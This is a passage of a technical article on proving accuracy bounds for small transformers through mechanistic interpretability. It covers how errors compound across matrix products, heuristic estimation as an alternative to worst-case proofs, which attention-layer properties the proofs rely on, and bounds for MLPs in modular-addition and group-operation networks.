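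This still requires the full product. One can avoid it because the largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the factors' largest singular values. For the four remainders, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, so the bound rises to about 43.

Finding singular values also takes time. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is the best substitute the team knows of that is always faster to check. It is never smaller than the largest singular value. The remainders have Frobenius norms of a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. The product of these norms is 1,932, and the bound becomes 2,732.

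| How one gets the number | Largest difference within a row | Equivalent steps in token value |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the error in full (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff, applied once after some multiplication | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Singular value of the multiplied-out error | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff, applied repeatedly | 97 | 14 |
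| Frobenius norms of the four remainders | 2,732 | 396 |

The vocabulary has only 64 tokens, so an error worth 396 steps would allow a 0 to get more attention than a 63. A proof using this bound could establish nothing about attention. Applying max row-diff once gives a tighter bound than the singular value of the full product and takes less computation. Removing two parts from each of the four matrices tightens the bound further, to 5.67. The main model is typical of the 151 models, across which the true value averages 1.99 and the Frobenius bound averages 2,670.

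### Why the bounds grow

Suppose one matrix multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by 4 and the second by 1, and another matrix does the reverse. Both have a largest singular value of 4, so the bound for their product is 16, but the product multiplies each coordinate by only 4. If both matrices had their 4 in the same coordinate, the product would stretch some vectors by 16. Someone who knows only the largest singular value of each matrix can't tell these cases apart and has to assume 16.

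The bound is already the best possible for the information it uses, so a better theorem about singular values wouldn't help. A tighter bound would need to account for how the directions in one matrix line up with those in the next, and the obvious way to find that out is to multiply the matrices. The Frobenius bound uses even less information. It would be exact only if each remainder had all its size in a single direction, but noise is spread over many directions.

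Each entry of the error is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products of four numbers. If the signs are random, most of the sum cancels, and its typical size is about √32,768 ≈ 181 times that of a single term. If all the signs agree, the sum is 32,768 times the size of a single term, which is about 181 times the typical case. Each further matrix of width 32 would multiply this ratio by another √32, or about 5.7. The provable limit on the noise therefore grows exponentially with the number of matrices, even though the noise itself can stay small at every stage.

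To test how random the remainders are, Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random values of the same typical size. In 100 trials, the largest difference within a row was 1.31 ± 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders still have some structure. The errors tend to be larger for larger tokens. The team suspects that training causes this, because a large maximum is more likely to be well above the next-largest token, so a little noise does less harm.

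### The resulting accuracy bounds

Besides the brute-force and cubic proofs, the team tried 100 sub-cubic ones. They combined ten ways of handling the error in EQKE with five ways of handling EU, trying each combination with and without the mean+diff trick. The table gives average bounds for lists of four. The third column gives the bounds for proofs that use only singular values to bound the errors.

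| Tables with a low-rank approximation | Bound with max row-diff | Bound with singular values only | FLOPs with max row-diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 (exact tables) | not applicable | 2²¹ |
| EQKE (query-key) | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 0.284 ± 0.072 | 2²² |
| EU (direct path) | 0.633 ± 0.062 | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |
| Both | 0.610 ± 0.060 | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |

With max row-diff, a low-rank EQKE lowers the bound by less than three percentage points. With singular values alone, it lowers the bound by more than half. For EU, the bound drops to 0.0000034, which means the proof certifies about 57 of the nearly 17 million lists. These are probably lists of four equal numbers, which the algorithm checks separately and exactly.

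When the bound on attention to the maximum is loose, the proof can still cover lists whose other tokens are further from the maximum. But error in EU, the direct path, adds to the logit difference however large the gap is. In the main model, full attention to the maximum usually puts the right answer's logit ahead by about 7 or more, so an error bound well above 7 makes nearly every test fail.

Applying max row-diff repeatedly to EQKE makes this part of the proof take time proportional to the number of weights. The average bound is then 0.316, or 0.283 if EU is also low-rank. In the main model with a low-rank EU, switching from one application to repeated ones lowers the bound from 0.635 to 0.293, which corresponds to an increase in the uniform gap from about 8 to about 18. The error bound grew by about 13 steps in token value, which is enough to explain the loss.

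Low-rank tables save almost no computation at this size, and the operation count for EQKE goes up. The method replaces v²d operations with vd², but the vocabulary size v is only twice the vector width d, so this saves a factor of two at best. Checking the singular value decompositions cancels this saving. In GPT-2, v is 65 times as large as d, so the saving would matter. The proof would still have to cover every pair of maximum and last token, but with far less computation per pair.

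### The table that resisted

All 100 sub-cubic proofs multiply out EVOU, so they still take O(v²d) operations. A rank-one part can describe attention in these models because attention follows a single scale from small numbers to large ones. It cannot describe copying, which needs the largest entry to be in a different column for almost every row. Every row of a rank-one table is a multiple of the same row, so the largest entries can fall in at most two columns, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones.

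The model does this with vectors of only 32 numbers for 64 tokens. Gross and colleagues don't have a good account of how, which they give as part of the reason they could not shorten the check. They also suggest that the check would need a more sophisticated algorithm based on convex hulls. This makes sense because the model can copy a token only if that token's output vector reaches further in some direction than all the others.

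### Understanding, length and tightness

The difficulty with EVOU fits the paper's broader claim that short proofs require understanding. The team tested this claim using unexplained dimensionality, which is how many numbers a proof treats as arbitrary. This count includes every entry in a table unless the proof uses the table's structure, in which case it includes only the numbers that the structure does not determine.

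At length 4, the count falls from 2³⁰ for brute force to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, 2¹³ for the sub-cubic proof with full tables, and 2¹² with a low-rank EQKE. Shorter proofs leave less unexplained, but this pattern comes mainly from the large steps from brute force to cubic and from cubic to sub-cubic. Both numbers barely vary among the sub-cubic proofs. The count also doesn't reflect how well a proof controls its errors. With a low-rank EQKE, it is 2¹² both for the proof that reaches 0.675 and for the one that reaches 0.284.

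Another test concerns faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network does. The explanation here is that attention depends on a single scale. The larger the ratio of EQKE's first singular value to its second, the closer this is to true. The ratio averages about 620 across models. For proofs that bound the error with singular values, a higher ratio goes with a tighter bound and accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between models (R² = 0.41). At other lengths and vocabulary sizes, R² lies between 0.22 and 0.42.

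Part of this correlation follows from how the proof works, since a smaller second singular value directly gives a smaller error bound. The result is still useful for grading explanations, as Gross and colleagues intend. If two explanations lead to proofs of the same length, the one with the tighter bound is probably closer to the truth. The comparison fails if the lengths differ. Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding have worse bounds, because they also compress more, and compression loses detail.

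### Noise that may have no short explanation

Gross and colleagues treat a loose bound as a sign that something about the network is not yet understood, but the remainders may contain little to understand. The team conjectures that in many cases no short, human-readable explanation exists for why random noise and approximation errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability would not fix the loose bounds.

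On AXRP, Gross gave the example of random vectors in a space with many dimensions, which are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. Verifying this for a particular collection means comparing every pair, and he said that a faster method would require either solving open problems in theoretical computer science or choosing the vectors by a systematic rule. This suggests changing the network instead of the proof. He was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Noise from circuits that do something useful elsewhere is harder to remove, because one can't just set it to zero. He said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

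Filan proposed computing a random selection of the error's entries instead of all of them. If 300 random entries are all small, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are large. For a table of 4,096 entries, this allows about 40 large ones of unknown size, so sampling doesn't replace a bound on the largest entry. Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with. He had started with proofs because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs, and because proofs need no assumptions about independence.

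### Estimates that presume independence

A more radical reply is to stop assuming the worst. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit that mathematicians already have. If nobody has pointed out a connection between two quantities X and Y, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

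Anyone can overturn this default estimate by showing that X and Y are correlated. The estimate differs from sampling because it comes from reasoning about the quantities, not from trying out cases. Gross and colleagues suggest such estimates as a possible way to avoid compounding errors.

For the error in EQKE, the presumption means treating the entries of the four remainders as unrelated. The experiment with random matrices shows that this would give roughly 1.31, which is much closer to the true 1.85 than any of the bounds but too low. A proof that used 1.31 as its e would be invalid, because some differences in the real table are larger. Using the presumption therefore means losing the guarantee that the resulting accuracy figure is never too high. The presumption is also weakest when an adversary may have chosen the weights, a case in which Filan noted that assuming random weights is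 a poor idea.

Researchers have also not agreed on a rule for which arguments to accept when making such an estimate. For Christiano and colleagues, the main open problem is to find a procedure that accepts sensible uses of the presumption and rejects spurious ones. They describe one simple formalisation and show that it is inadequate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search with an estimator that takes a set of heuristic arguments as input and is meant to return an answer that is reasonable given all of them.

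Gross thinks proofs for the structured parts of a network could be combined with heuristic or sampling-based estimates for the noise. He stressed that this is his own view, not that of ARC, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper. With such a combination, the guarantee for the whole network would be only as strong as the estimate for the noise.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* replaced the standard of a worst-case guarantee with a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The talk *Low probability estimation* states the underlying conjecture, the "matching sampling principle". It holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

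The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), which estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights on normally distributed inputs. Without running the network, the method starts from the known input distribution and works out how each layer changes its cumulants, which are summary statistics that include the mean and variance. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the estimates for wide networks are more accurate than those from sampling, both in theory and in practice.

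One can run the method on any particular set of weights, but the theorem only concerns the average error over random weights as the width goes to infinity. It therefore gives no guarantee for any single network, whereas the certificates for the Max-of-K models do. Here too, the current methods break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, a platform that is running a contest with ARC to find better ones.

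Trained networks are the larger gap, since training creates the correlations that the presumption ignores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported some progress on trained two-layer MLPs in 2025, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling trained networks is essential for practical use and still to be done. One idea is to give the estimator "advice", a description of the structure in the weights, such that the actual weights look like a random draw from a distribution with that structure. For EQKE, the advice could consist of the rank-one parts and the typical size of the remaining noise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that tools for finding such structure as it appears during training are still needed. It also lists the need for a way to handle real-world inputs, such as the text that people send to ChatGPT, for which nobody has a formula.

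## Which properties of an attention layer the method relies on

The general argument Q holds for any weights, but only for models with the same architecture as the Max-of-K transformers. A new architecture may need a new Q, and according to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the difficulty of writing such proofs by hand is the key bottleneck in applying them to larger models. How much of Q has to be rewritten depends on which parts of the architecture it uses.

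### Valid bounds and tight bounds

Gross and colleagues use two kinds of fact about their models. Architectural facts follow from how the network computes its output, for example that softmax weights are positive. Q relies on these, and if one of them fails, the computation C can return a number above the true accuracy. The learned facts, which result from training, are that attention rises with token size, the head copies, and the order of the list hardly matters. Q does not rely on these, so if one of them fails, the bound may drop but is still true.

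The bound can depend heavily on learned properties, such as how much the position values differ. In the trained models, assuming the worst position value barely lowers the bound. But if the position values differed by 10, they could outweigh the right answer's lead, which is typically about 7 or more in the main model. Nearly every case could then fail, and the bound could drop close to zero, even for an accurate model.

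Large position terms in the attention scores would weaken the proof in a different way. Suppose the scores at two positions differed by 3 for the same token. The favoured position would then get e³ ≈ 20 times the raw weight of the other, the same effect as raising its token's value by about 2.4. If the favoured position held 58 and the other held 60, the 58 would get more attention, and the model would probably answer 58. If the tokens were swapped, it would answer correctly. A case passes only if both orders do, so the proof would also fail to cover lists in the order the model gets right.

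A few assumptions affect the length of the proof but not whether the bound is valid. For example, assuming that the vocabulary is larger than both the vector width and the list length keeps the running time cubic.

### The architectural conditions

| Property | Step that uses it |
|---|---|
| Additive residual stream and linear final matrix | Splitting a logit difference into the direct path and the attention head |
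| Attention scores that depend on two positions | Looking up scores in a table of token pairs |
| Position vectors added to token embeddings | Writing each raw weight as a token part times a position part |
| Positive softmax weights | Replacing mixed lists with pure sequences |
| Softmax weights that sum to one | Replacing the position values with their maximum |
| Output at one position | Keeping the last token fixed while other tokens change |
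| Finite vocabulary | Trying every filler and counting lists |
| A single head | Using the same pure sequences for the whole attention layer |

The method relies first on the residual stream being purely additive, because otherwise there would be no separate tables to check. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is very unusual among neural networks. Even ResNets, the most similar architecture in widespread use, apply non-linear functions to their residual stream. Suppose a model replaced negative numbers with zero just before the final matrix, and two parts contributed −3 and 2 to the same coordinate. Treating the parts separately would give 0 and 2, which add up to 2, but the correct result would be 0 because the parts sum to −1.

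Each attention score is bilinear in the vectors at two positions, which means that it is linear in either vector when the other is held fixed. The lookup table requires only that each score depend on two positions, which gives one entry per pair. The low-rank approximations also require bilinearity, which makes the table a product of matrices. If a score depended on three positions, the table would need 64³ = 262,144 entries, and replacing one token would change many scores at once.

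### What softmax contributes

A rearrangement of the test shows why the weights need to be positive and sum to one. For one wrong answer, let c be the direct path's part of the logit difference plus the worst position value, and let Rᵢ be the raw weight of position i. The upper bound on the logit difference is

c + Σ Rᵢ v(tᵢ) / Σ Rᵢ

The raw weights are positive, so multiplying by their total does not change the sign. The bound is therefore negative exactly when

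Σ Rᵢ (v(tᵢ) + c) < 0

With the denominator gone, each position contributes a separate term, which gives another way to see why checking pure sequences is enough. In the Max-of-K models, Rᵢ is A(tᵢ)B(i), so a filler t at position i contributes B(i) times A(t)(v(t) + c). The filler with the highest A(t)(v(t) + c) is the worst choice at every position, so a worst-case list can use it throughout.

With negative weights, the sign could change in the first step, and a weighted average could lie outside the range of its values. For example, weights of 2 and −1 sum to one, but with values of 1 and 0 they give an average of 2. Attention without the exponential can produce negative weights.

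If the weights are positive but each is computed independently, they need not sum to one, and the total can exceed the largest position value. For example, four positions that each have a weight of 0.9 and a position value of 0.1 give a total of 0.36. The proof would have to multiply the largest value by the number of positions to bound the total. This kind of attention would otherwise be easier to handle, because without a shared denominator one could find the worst token at each position separately from the start.

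### One output and finitely many tokens

The proof keeps the last token fixed, but a language model makes a prediction at every position. In a one-layer model where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, every position is the last position of a shorter list, so one can repeat the proof for each position. The average of these bounds is a lower bound on the average accuracy. To bound how often all the predictions are right at once, one adds up the shares of lists left uncertified at each position and subtracts the total from 1. With bounds of 0.95 at four positions, all four predictions would be right on at least 80% of lists.

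The finite vocabulary matters for C more than for the theorem about softmax. The argument with fractions compares only the tokens that appear in one list, so it would also work if tokens were real numbers. But C tries every filler and counts how many pass, so it needs a finite number of them. For real-valued tokens, one could divide the range of possible tokens into intervals and bound the table entries over each interval, but this would give a looser bound.

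Gross and colleagues point out that brute force can in principle work even on an infinite set of inputs, provided the set is compact (as a closed interval is) and a computer can calculate the probability density of the inputs. This result does not bound how long the calculation would take.

### Biases

A bias is a learned constant that a layer adds to its result. The Max-of-K models have no biases, but the proof could include them without becoming looser. Elhage and colleagues note that one can always fold biases into the weights by giving every vector an extra coordinate fixed at one.

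With biases b_Q and b_K on the queries and keys, the score before division by √32 becomes

h₃QKᵀhᵢᵀ + b_QKᵀhᵢᵀ + h₃Qb_Kᵀ + b_Qb_Kᵀ

The second term depends only on the attended token and its position, so one can add it to the existing tables. The last two terms are the same for all attended positions, so they cancel in the softmax.

Because the attention weights sum to one, a bias on the value vectors adds a fixed number to each output score, whatever the weights are. The biases on the head's output and on the final matrix also add fixed numbers. Together, they change each logit difference by a constant that depends only on the wrong answer and the maximum. One can add these numbers to every row of EU and leave the rest of the proof unchanged.

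### Rotary and other position embeddings

The argument for pure sequences works only if attention scores split into a token part and a position part, as they do in the Max-of-K models. Rotary position embeddings, which many language models use, leave the token embeddings unchanged and rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The score then depends on the two tokens and the distance between them, and it generally doesn't split into separate token and position parts. The score table therefore needs one layer for each distance, so it has 16,384 entries at length 4 and 81,920 at length 20.

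A larger table is feasible, but the reduction to pure sequences can fail. Suppose x has a raw weight of 5 in the first position and 1 in the second, while y has 1 in the first and 5 in the second. Both have value 1, and the rest of the list is one fixed token with raw weight 1 and value 0. Two x's give a score of 6/7 ≈ 0.86, and so do two y's. With x first and y second, the score is 10/11 ≈ 0.91, which is worse than either pure list. The existing C could therefore give a bound that is too high for such a model.

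The test without a denominator offers a way to repair the proof. Suppose the maxima and the last token contribute −M to the sum, and there are n fillers. If each filler contributes less than M/n at its position, the total is negative. The program can check every filler at every distance separately, count the fillers that pass at each position, and multiply the counts. It also has to decide where the maxima go. At length 20, it would assume the least favourable positions for them instead of trying every arrangement, which makes the bound looser but keeps it valid.

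Rotary embeddings also simplify one part of the proof. Elhage and colleagues note that these embeddings put no information about position into the residual stream. The proof therefore no longer needs the PVOU term or the step that puts full weight on the worst position value.

Elhage and colleagues used a third method in their own models, adding position vectors only to the input of the query and key matrices. This method suits this kind of proof better than the other two. The score still splits into a token part and a position part, so pure sequences are enough, and there are no position values to bound.

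### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The divisor varies with the input, but Elhage and colleagues explain that everything except the division is a fixed linear step or a constant, which one can absorb into the neighbouring matrices.

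Before the first attention layer, the vector at position i is E[tᵢ] + P[i], so the normalisation divisor depends on only one token and one position. One can therefore normalise all 64 × 4 = 256 possible vectors in advance and use the results instead. The score table and the output-value table then have 64 × 256 = 16,384 entries each. The direct path doesn't change, because in this design the head takes a normalised copy as input and the residual stream keeps the original vector.

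With normalisation, the tables still exist, but they generally can't be split into token and position parts, because both the token and the position affect the divisor. This is the same as with rotary embeddings, except that the values also depend on position. The test without a denominator also works here, with v(t, i) in place of v(t). If the residual stream contains no position vectors, normalisation only changes each token's embedding, and the original proof works. Elhage and colleagues handle the first normalisation this way in their one-layer models.

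Many transformers also normalise the last vector just before the final matrix, dividing it by a number, σ, that depends on the whole list. If there is no bias, all 64 output scores are divided by σ, which is always positive because implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero. A logit difference of −3 might become −1.5 or −0.75, but it stays negative, so an accuracy proof can ignore the division as long as it includes the normalisation's fixed linear steps in the final matrix. A proof about log-loss has to account for the division, because log-loss depends on the size of the differences. With two possible answers, a lead of 2 gives the correct one a probability of 88%, while a lead of 1 gives it 73%.

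A bias after the division changes this. It adds a constant β(j) to the logit difference, which becomes

Δ(j)/σ + β(j)

If Δ(j) is −3 and β(j) is 1, the result is −0.5 when σ is 2 and +0.25 when σ is 4, so the size of σ can now determine whether the answer is right. If β(j) is zero or negative, a negative Δ(j) is still sufficient. Otherwise the proof needs an upper limit on σ, and one can compute a valid but pessimistic limit from single tokens. The standard deviation of the entries of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their standard deviations, and for a weighted average it is at most the largest one among the vectors averaged. So σ is at most the standard deviation of the last position's own vector plus the largest standard deviation among the vectors that the head averages, with a small allowance for the added constant.

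Elhage and colleagues suggest training models with batch normalisation instead. After training, its averages and divisors are fixed, so one could fold the whole step into the weights.

### Several heads

A layer with several heads is usually described as joining the heads' results and multiplying them by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. The logit difference is therefore the direct path's contribution plus one softmax average for each head. Each head has its own pair tables, and its average has its own denominator.

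The argument about two positions fails because the heads have separate denominators. Suppose a fixed token has raw weight 1 and value 0 in each of two heads. Head 1 gives x a raw weight of 10 and a value of 1, and gives y a raw weight of 1 and a value of 0. Head 2 does the same with x and y swapped.

| Tokens in the two positions | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x | 20/21 = 0.952 | 0 | 0.952 |
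| y, y | 0 | 20/21 = 0.952 | 0.952 |
| x, y | 10/12 = 0.833 | 10/12 = 0.833 | 1.667 |

In each head, the score of the mixed list lies between the scores of the two pure lists, as the lemma requires. But each head has a different worst filler, and one copy of that filler raises the head's score most of the way to the higher of its two pure-list scores. Summed over the heads, the mixed list therefore scores much higher than either pure list.

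This would make the existing way of counting lists unsound. If the direct path contributes −1.5, both pure lists have a logit difference of about −0.55, so x and y both pass. The program would then count the mixed list as right, although its logit difference is +0.17.

A valid proof can bound each head separately, using that head's own worst filler and order. Here the bounds add up to 0.952 + 0.952 = 1.905, above the true maximum of 1.667. To count lists, the program could give each head a limit, with the limits adding up to no more than the direct path's margin of 1.5. A filler passes only if its pure score is below the limit in every head. With limits of 1 and 0.5, x passes and y fails, so the program certifies the list with two x's but not the mixed one. As with the table of gaps, the search for good limits doesn't count towards the proof's length.

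Bounding the heads separately can give a looser result. If the direct path contributed −1.8, the mixed list would have a logit difference of −0.13, so the model would be right. But the separate limits would have to sum to more than 1.9 for both fillers to pass, so the program couldn't certify the list. How much this matters depends on what the heads have learned. If they all have the same worst filler in the same order, bounding them separately doesn't loosen the bound.

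An exact test would need to consider more tokens at once. With two heads, multiplying the logit difference by both heads' denominators gives a sum over pairs of positions, where each term depends on the token each head attends to. With H heads, each term can depend on H attended tokens.

### What one layer can compute from pairs

The pair tables also suggest a limit on what an attention layer can do. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) made this limit precise in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* by comparing two tasks. The input to both is a list of N whole numbers x₁, …, x_N, each from 1 to M.

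- Match2 outputs 1 at position i if there is a position j such that xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M, and 0 otherwise.
- Match3 outputs 1 at position i if there are positions j and k such that xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ is a multiple of M, and 0 otherwise.

If M is 10, for example, a 3 and a 7 form a matching pair, and 2, 3 and 5 form a matching triple.

One head is enough for Match2 (their Theorem 6). For any N, any M that grows at most polynomially with N, and a precision of O(log M) bits, there is a one-layer transformer with a single head and embedding dimension 3 that computes Match2 correctly on every input. The construction turns each number into an angle, so that the attention score is proportional to the cosine of 2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M. The cosine reaches its maximum exactly when the two numbers match, and multiplying it by a large constant makes the weight of every other pair nearly zero. A blank token at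 the end of the list can receive the attention when there is no match.

Theorem 7 concerns Match3. Let H be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension inside each head, and p the number of bits of precision. There is a constant c > 0 such that for every sufficiently large N and every M ≥ N + 1, if

m · p · H ≤ c · N / log log N

then no one-layer transformer of this size computes Match3 correctly on every input.

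The proof uses a known result about communication. Two people each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 in the same position. Any deterministic method that always gives the right answer requires them to exchange at least n bits in the worst case. Sanford and colleagues show that a small layer that computed Match3 would let the two people find out by exchanging fewer than n bits.

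Their definition of a transformer allows any function to process each position separately before and after the attention layer. The limit therefore comes from how attention combines positions, and more powerful processing of single positions wouldn't remove it.

But the theorem is about what a layer can compute, and it doesn't limit how long a proof about the layer has to be. A proof about a layer that works with pairs may still have to check triples, as the cubic proof does for the last token, the maximum and the filler. The theorem also requires correct output on every input. A layer too small for Match3 must fail on some input, but its average accuracy could still be high, and a proof could still establish a high bound.

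The theorem doesn't directly apply to the Max-of-K models because it holds only for lists that are long relative to m · p · H. With one head, 32 dimensions and 32-bit numbers, m · p · H is 1,024, while the longest lists have 20 tokens. Large models don't easily meet this condition either. Sanford and colleagues give GPT-3's context length as 2,048 and its embedding dimension as 128. At 16 bits of precision, a single head gives 128 × 16 = 2,048, and GPT-3 has many heads in each layer. The theorem becomes relevant when the context grows much faster than the heads do.

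Match2 is closer to the tasks for which this kind of proof works well. Gross and colleagues say their theorems apply much more generally to tasks that retrieve an element from a list, and Match2 amounts to checking whether a list contains the one number that matches a given xᵢ. A proof could keep xᵢ and its matching number fixed and replace the other tokens with copies of a single filler, provided the final step only compares the head's output with a threshold.

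Sanford and colleagues also describe ways around the limit for triples. One is third-order attention, in which each score involves three positions. A single third-order unit can compute Match3 efficiently, but a proof about such a layer would have to start from tables of triples. Another is to make the task easier by requiring all three numbers to lie within K positions of the first. One ordinary layer is then enough, with an embedding dimension proportional to K log N. They suspect that language rarely requires unrestricted matching of triples, since a subject, verb and object are usually close together.

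If the second and third numbers must be neighbours, two layers with an embedding dimension of 3 are enough. The first layer adds each number to its neighbour, and the second checks whether a single number matches one of these sums. Each score in the second layer still compares only two positions, but one of them carries information about two tokens, so a table of token pairs no longer covers every score.

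## MLPs and stacked layers

Unlike the Max-of-K models, full-size transformers follow each attention layer with an MLP and repeat the pair many times. The small tables used in the short proofs can't describe MLPs or stacked layers exactly.

### Why an MLP has no exact pair tables

An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is called a neuron. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

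An MLP placed before any attention would cause no difficulty, because its input would depend on only one token and one position, so a program could compute all its possible outputs in advance. After attention, the vector at a position is a sum of contributions from several tokens, and the ReLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the ReLUs.

Suppose a neuron adds three contributions, each 0 or 1 depending on one token, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 if all three contributions are 1, and 0 otherwise. No three pair tables can add up to this output. Over the eight combinations of contributions, adding the outputs with no 0s or two 0s and subtracting those with one or three 0s gives 1 for the neuron. The same calculation gives 0 for any sum of pair tables, because each table entry used is added once and subtracted once. By the same argument, if a neuron has k contributions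 and subtracts k − 1, its output can't be a sum of tables that each cover fewer than k tokens. A single table for all k tokens has as many entries as there are inputs, so using it is brute force again.

If a neuron's input is positive on every sequence, ReLU never changes it, and a proof can multiply out the neuron's weights like any other matrix product. If the input is always negative, the neuron contributes nothing. For neurons whose input is positive on some sequences and negative on others, a proof can assume the worst case. In a one-layer model with a single head, a neuron's input is a direct-path term plus a softmax average, so pure sequences give its highest and lowest values, and ReLU can't reverse their order.

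Bounding each neuron separately assumes that all of them can reach their worst cases at once. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s lies between −1 and 1. Each can reach 1, so separate bounds allow a total of 2. The true total is the absolute value of s, which is never above 1. With hundreds of neurons, these overestimates can add up to more than the right answer's lead over the other answers.

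So a tight and short proof has to use the structure in how the neurons work together. Two follow-ups to the Max-of-K study, both co-authored by Gross, found such structure in small networks trained on algebra.

### An MLP that computes an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 and 30 give 11. The attention weights are fixed at 1/2, so all the non-linear computation happens in the MLP, which has 512 neurons. The models answer all 3,481 possible pairs correctly.

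Earlier research had established most of the algorithm. The model represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle ωa, where ω is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction ω(a + b)/2, at a distance from the centre that depends on a − b. The MLP then doubles this angle to ω(a + b), and the final matrix compares the result with the angle ωc of each possible answer c. Researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every pair, but they didn't know how the MLP did it.

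Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has an angle φᵢ of its own. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, its contribution to the score of c is close to

wᵢ · ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(ωc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ is a weight. The angles of the neurons that share a frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such terms is therefore a way of approximating an integral, in which each neuron supplies one rectangle under a curve, with wᵢ as its width. The integral has a simple exact value:

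∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer.

This makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without running it. ReLU(x) can be split into x/2 + |x|/2. The first half is linear, so tables with one entry per input number and answer describe it exactly. For the second half, the slope of the curve is never more than 2 in either direction, whatever a, b and c are, so within one rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. A rectangle 0.05 wide with φᵢ at its centre therefore adds an error of at most 2 × 0.025² = 0.00125. One pass through the neurons adds up these limits, and a second sum allows for neurons whose output angle is not exactly 2φᵢ. The total does not depend on a, b or c, so it bounds the error for every input.

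The results for the main model are below, as a share of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 would be worthless, because assuming that this part of the MLP outputs nothing gives the same bound.

| Frequency | True error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds give some information about the MLP, but they are 10 to 16 times the true error. If all the rectangles were 0.05 wide with their angles in the centre, the bound would be under 0.2. The real angles are unevenly spaced, so the rectangles crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others. Errors from neighbouring places partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute the cancellation quickly.

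Computing the bound takes O(d + p) operations, where d is the number of neurons and p is 59. Ignoring constant factors, that is 571 operations, compared with about 228 million for running the MLP on every pair. The figure of 571 somewhat understates the short method's work, because it leaves out extracting the angles from the weights.

It also leaves out several parts of the model, such as the biases and the route around the MLP, so the result bounds one source of error but does not yet bound accuracy. In the integral, the right answer's lead shrinks when a − b makes the averaged point fall near the centre of the circle, but the trained models' scores depend on a − b much less than the integral implies. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which the integral omits, and this response helps where the main term is weak. A proof of high accuracy would probably have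 to include it.

The explanation doesn't fit every trained network. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and its output. These models have 358 model-frequency pairs, and in 295 of them the true errors are all below 0.1. The median bound for those 295 pairs is just under half the trivial bound.

### A network with a symmetry

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain accuracy bounds. Their task is to combine two elements of a group, a set with an operation that one can always undo. The main example is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network has no attention. For inputs x and y, the score of answer z is

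bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where the sum runs over 128 neurons and u, l and r are tables of learned weights. Each neuron applies ReLU to a sum of two token contributions, which is the case that has no exact tables in general.

The team found that in many trained networks the score of z depends, to a good approximation, only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. This combination leaves all five objects in place exactly when z is the correct answer. If this symmetry held perfectly, the correct answer would get the same score on every input, and so would the highest-scoring wrong answer, so running the network on one pair would be enough to check all 14,400.

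The neurons produce this symmetry together. The simplest case uses five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, similar to the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each rearrangement x corresponds to a 4-by-4 matrix ρ(x) that only swaps these five vectors among themselves. There is a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs (b, b′) of vectors, and all of them share one more fixed vector a. Their joint contribution to the score is

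−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

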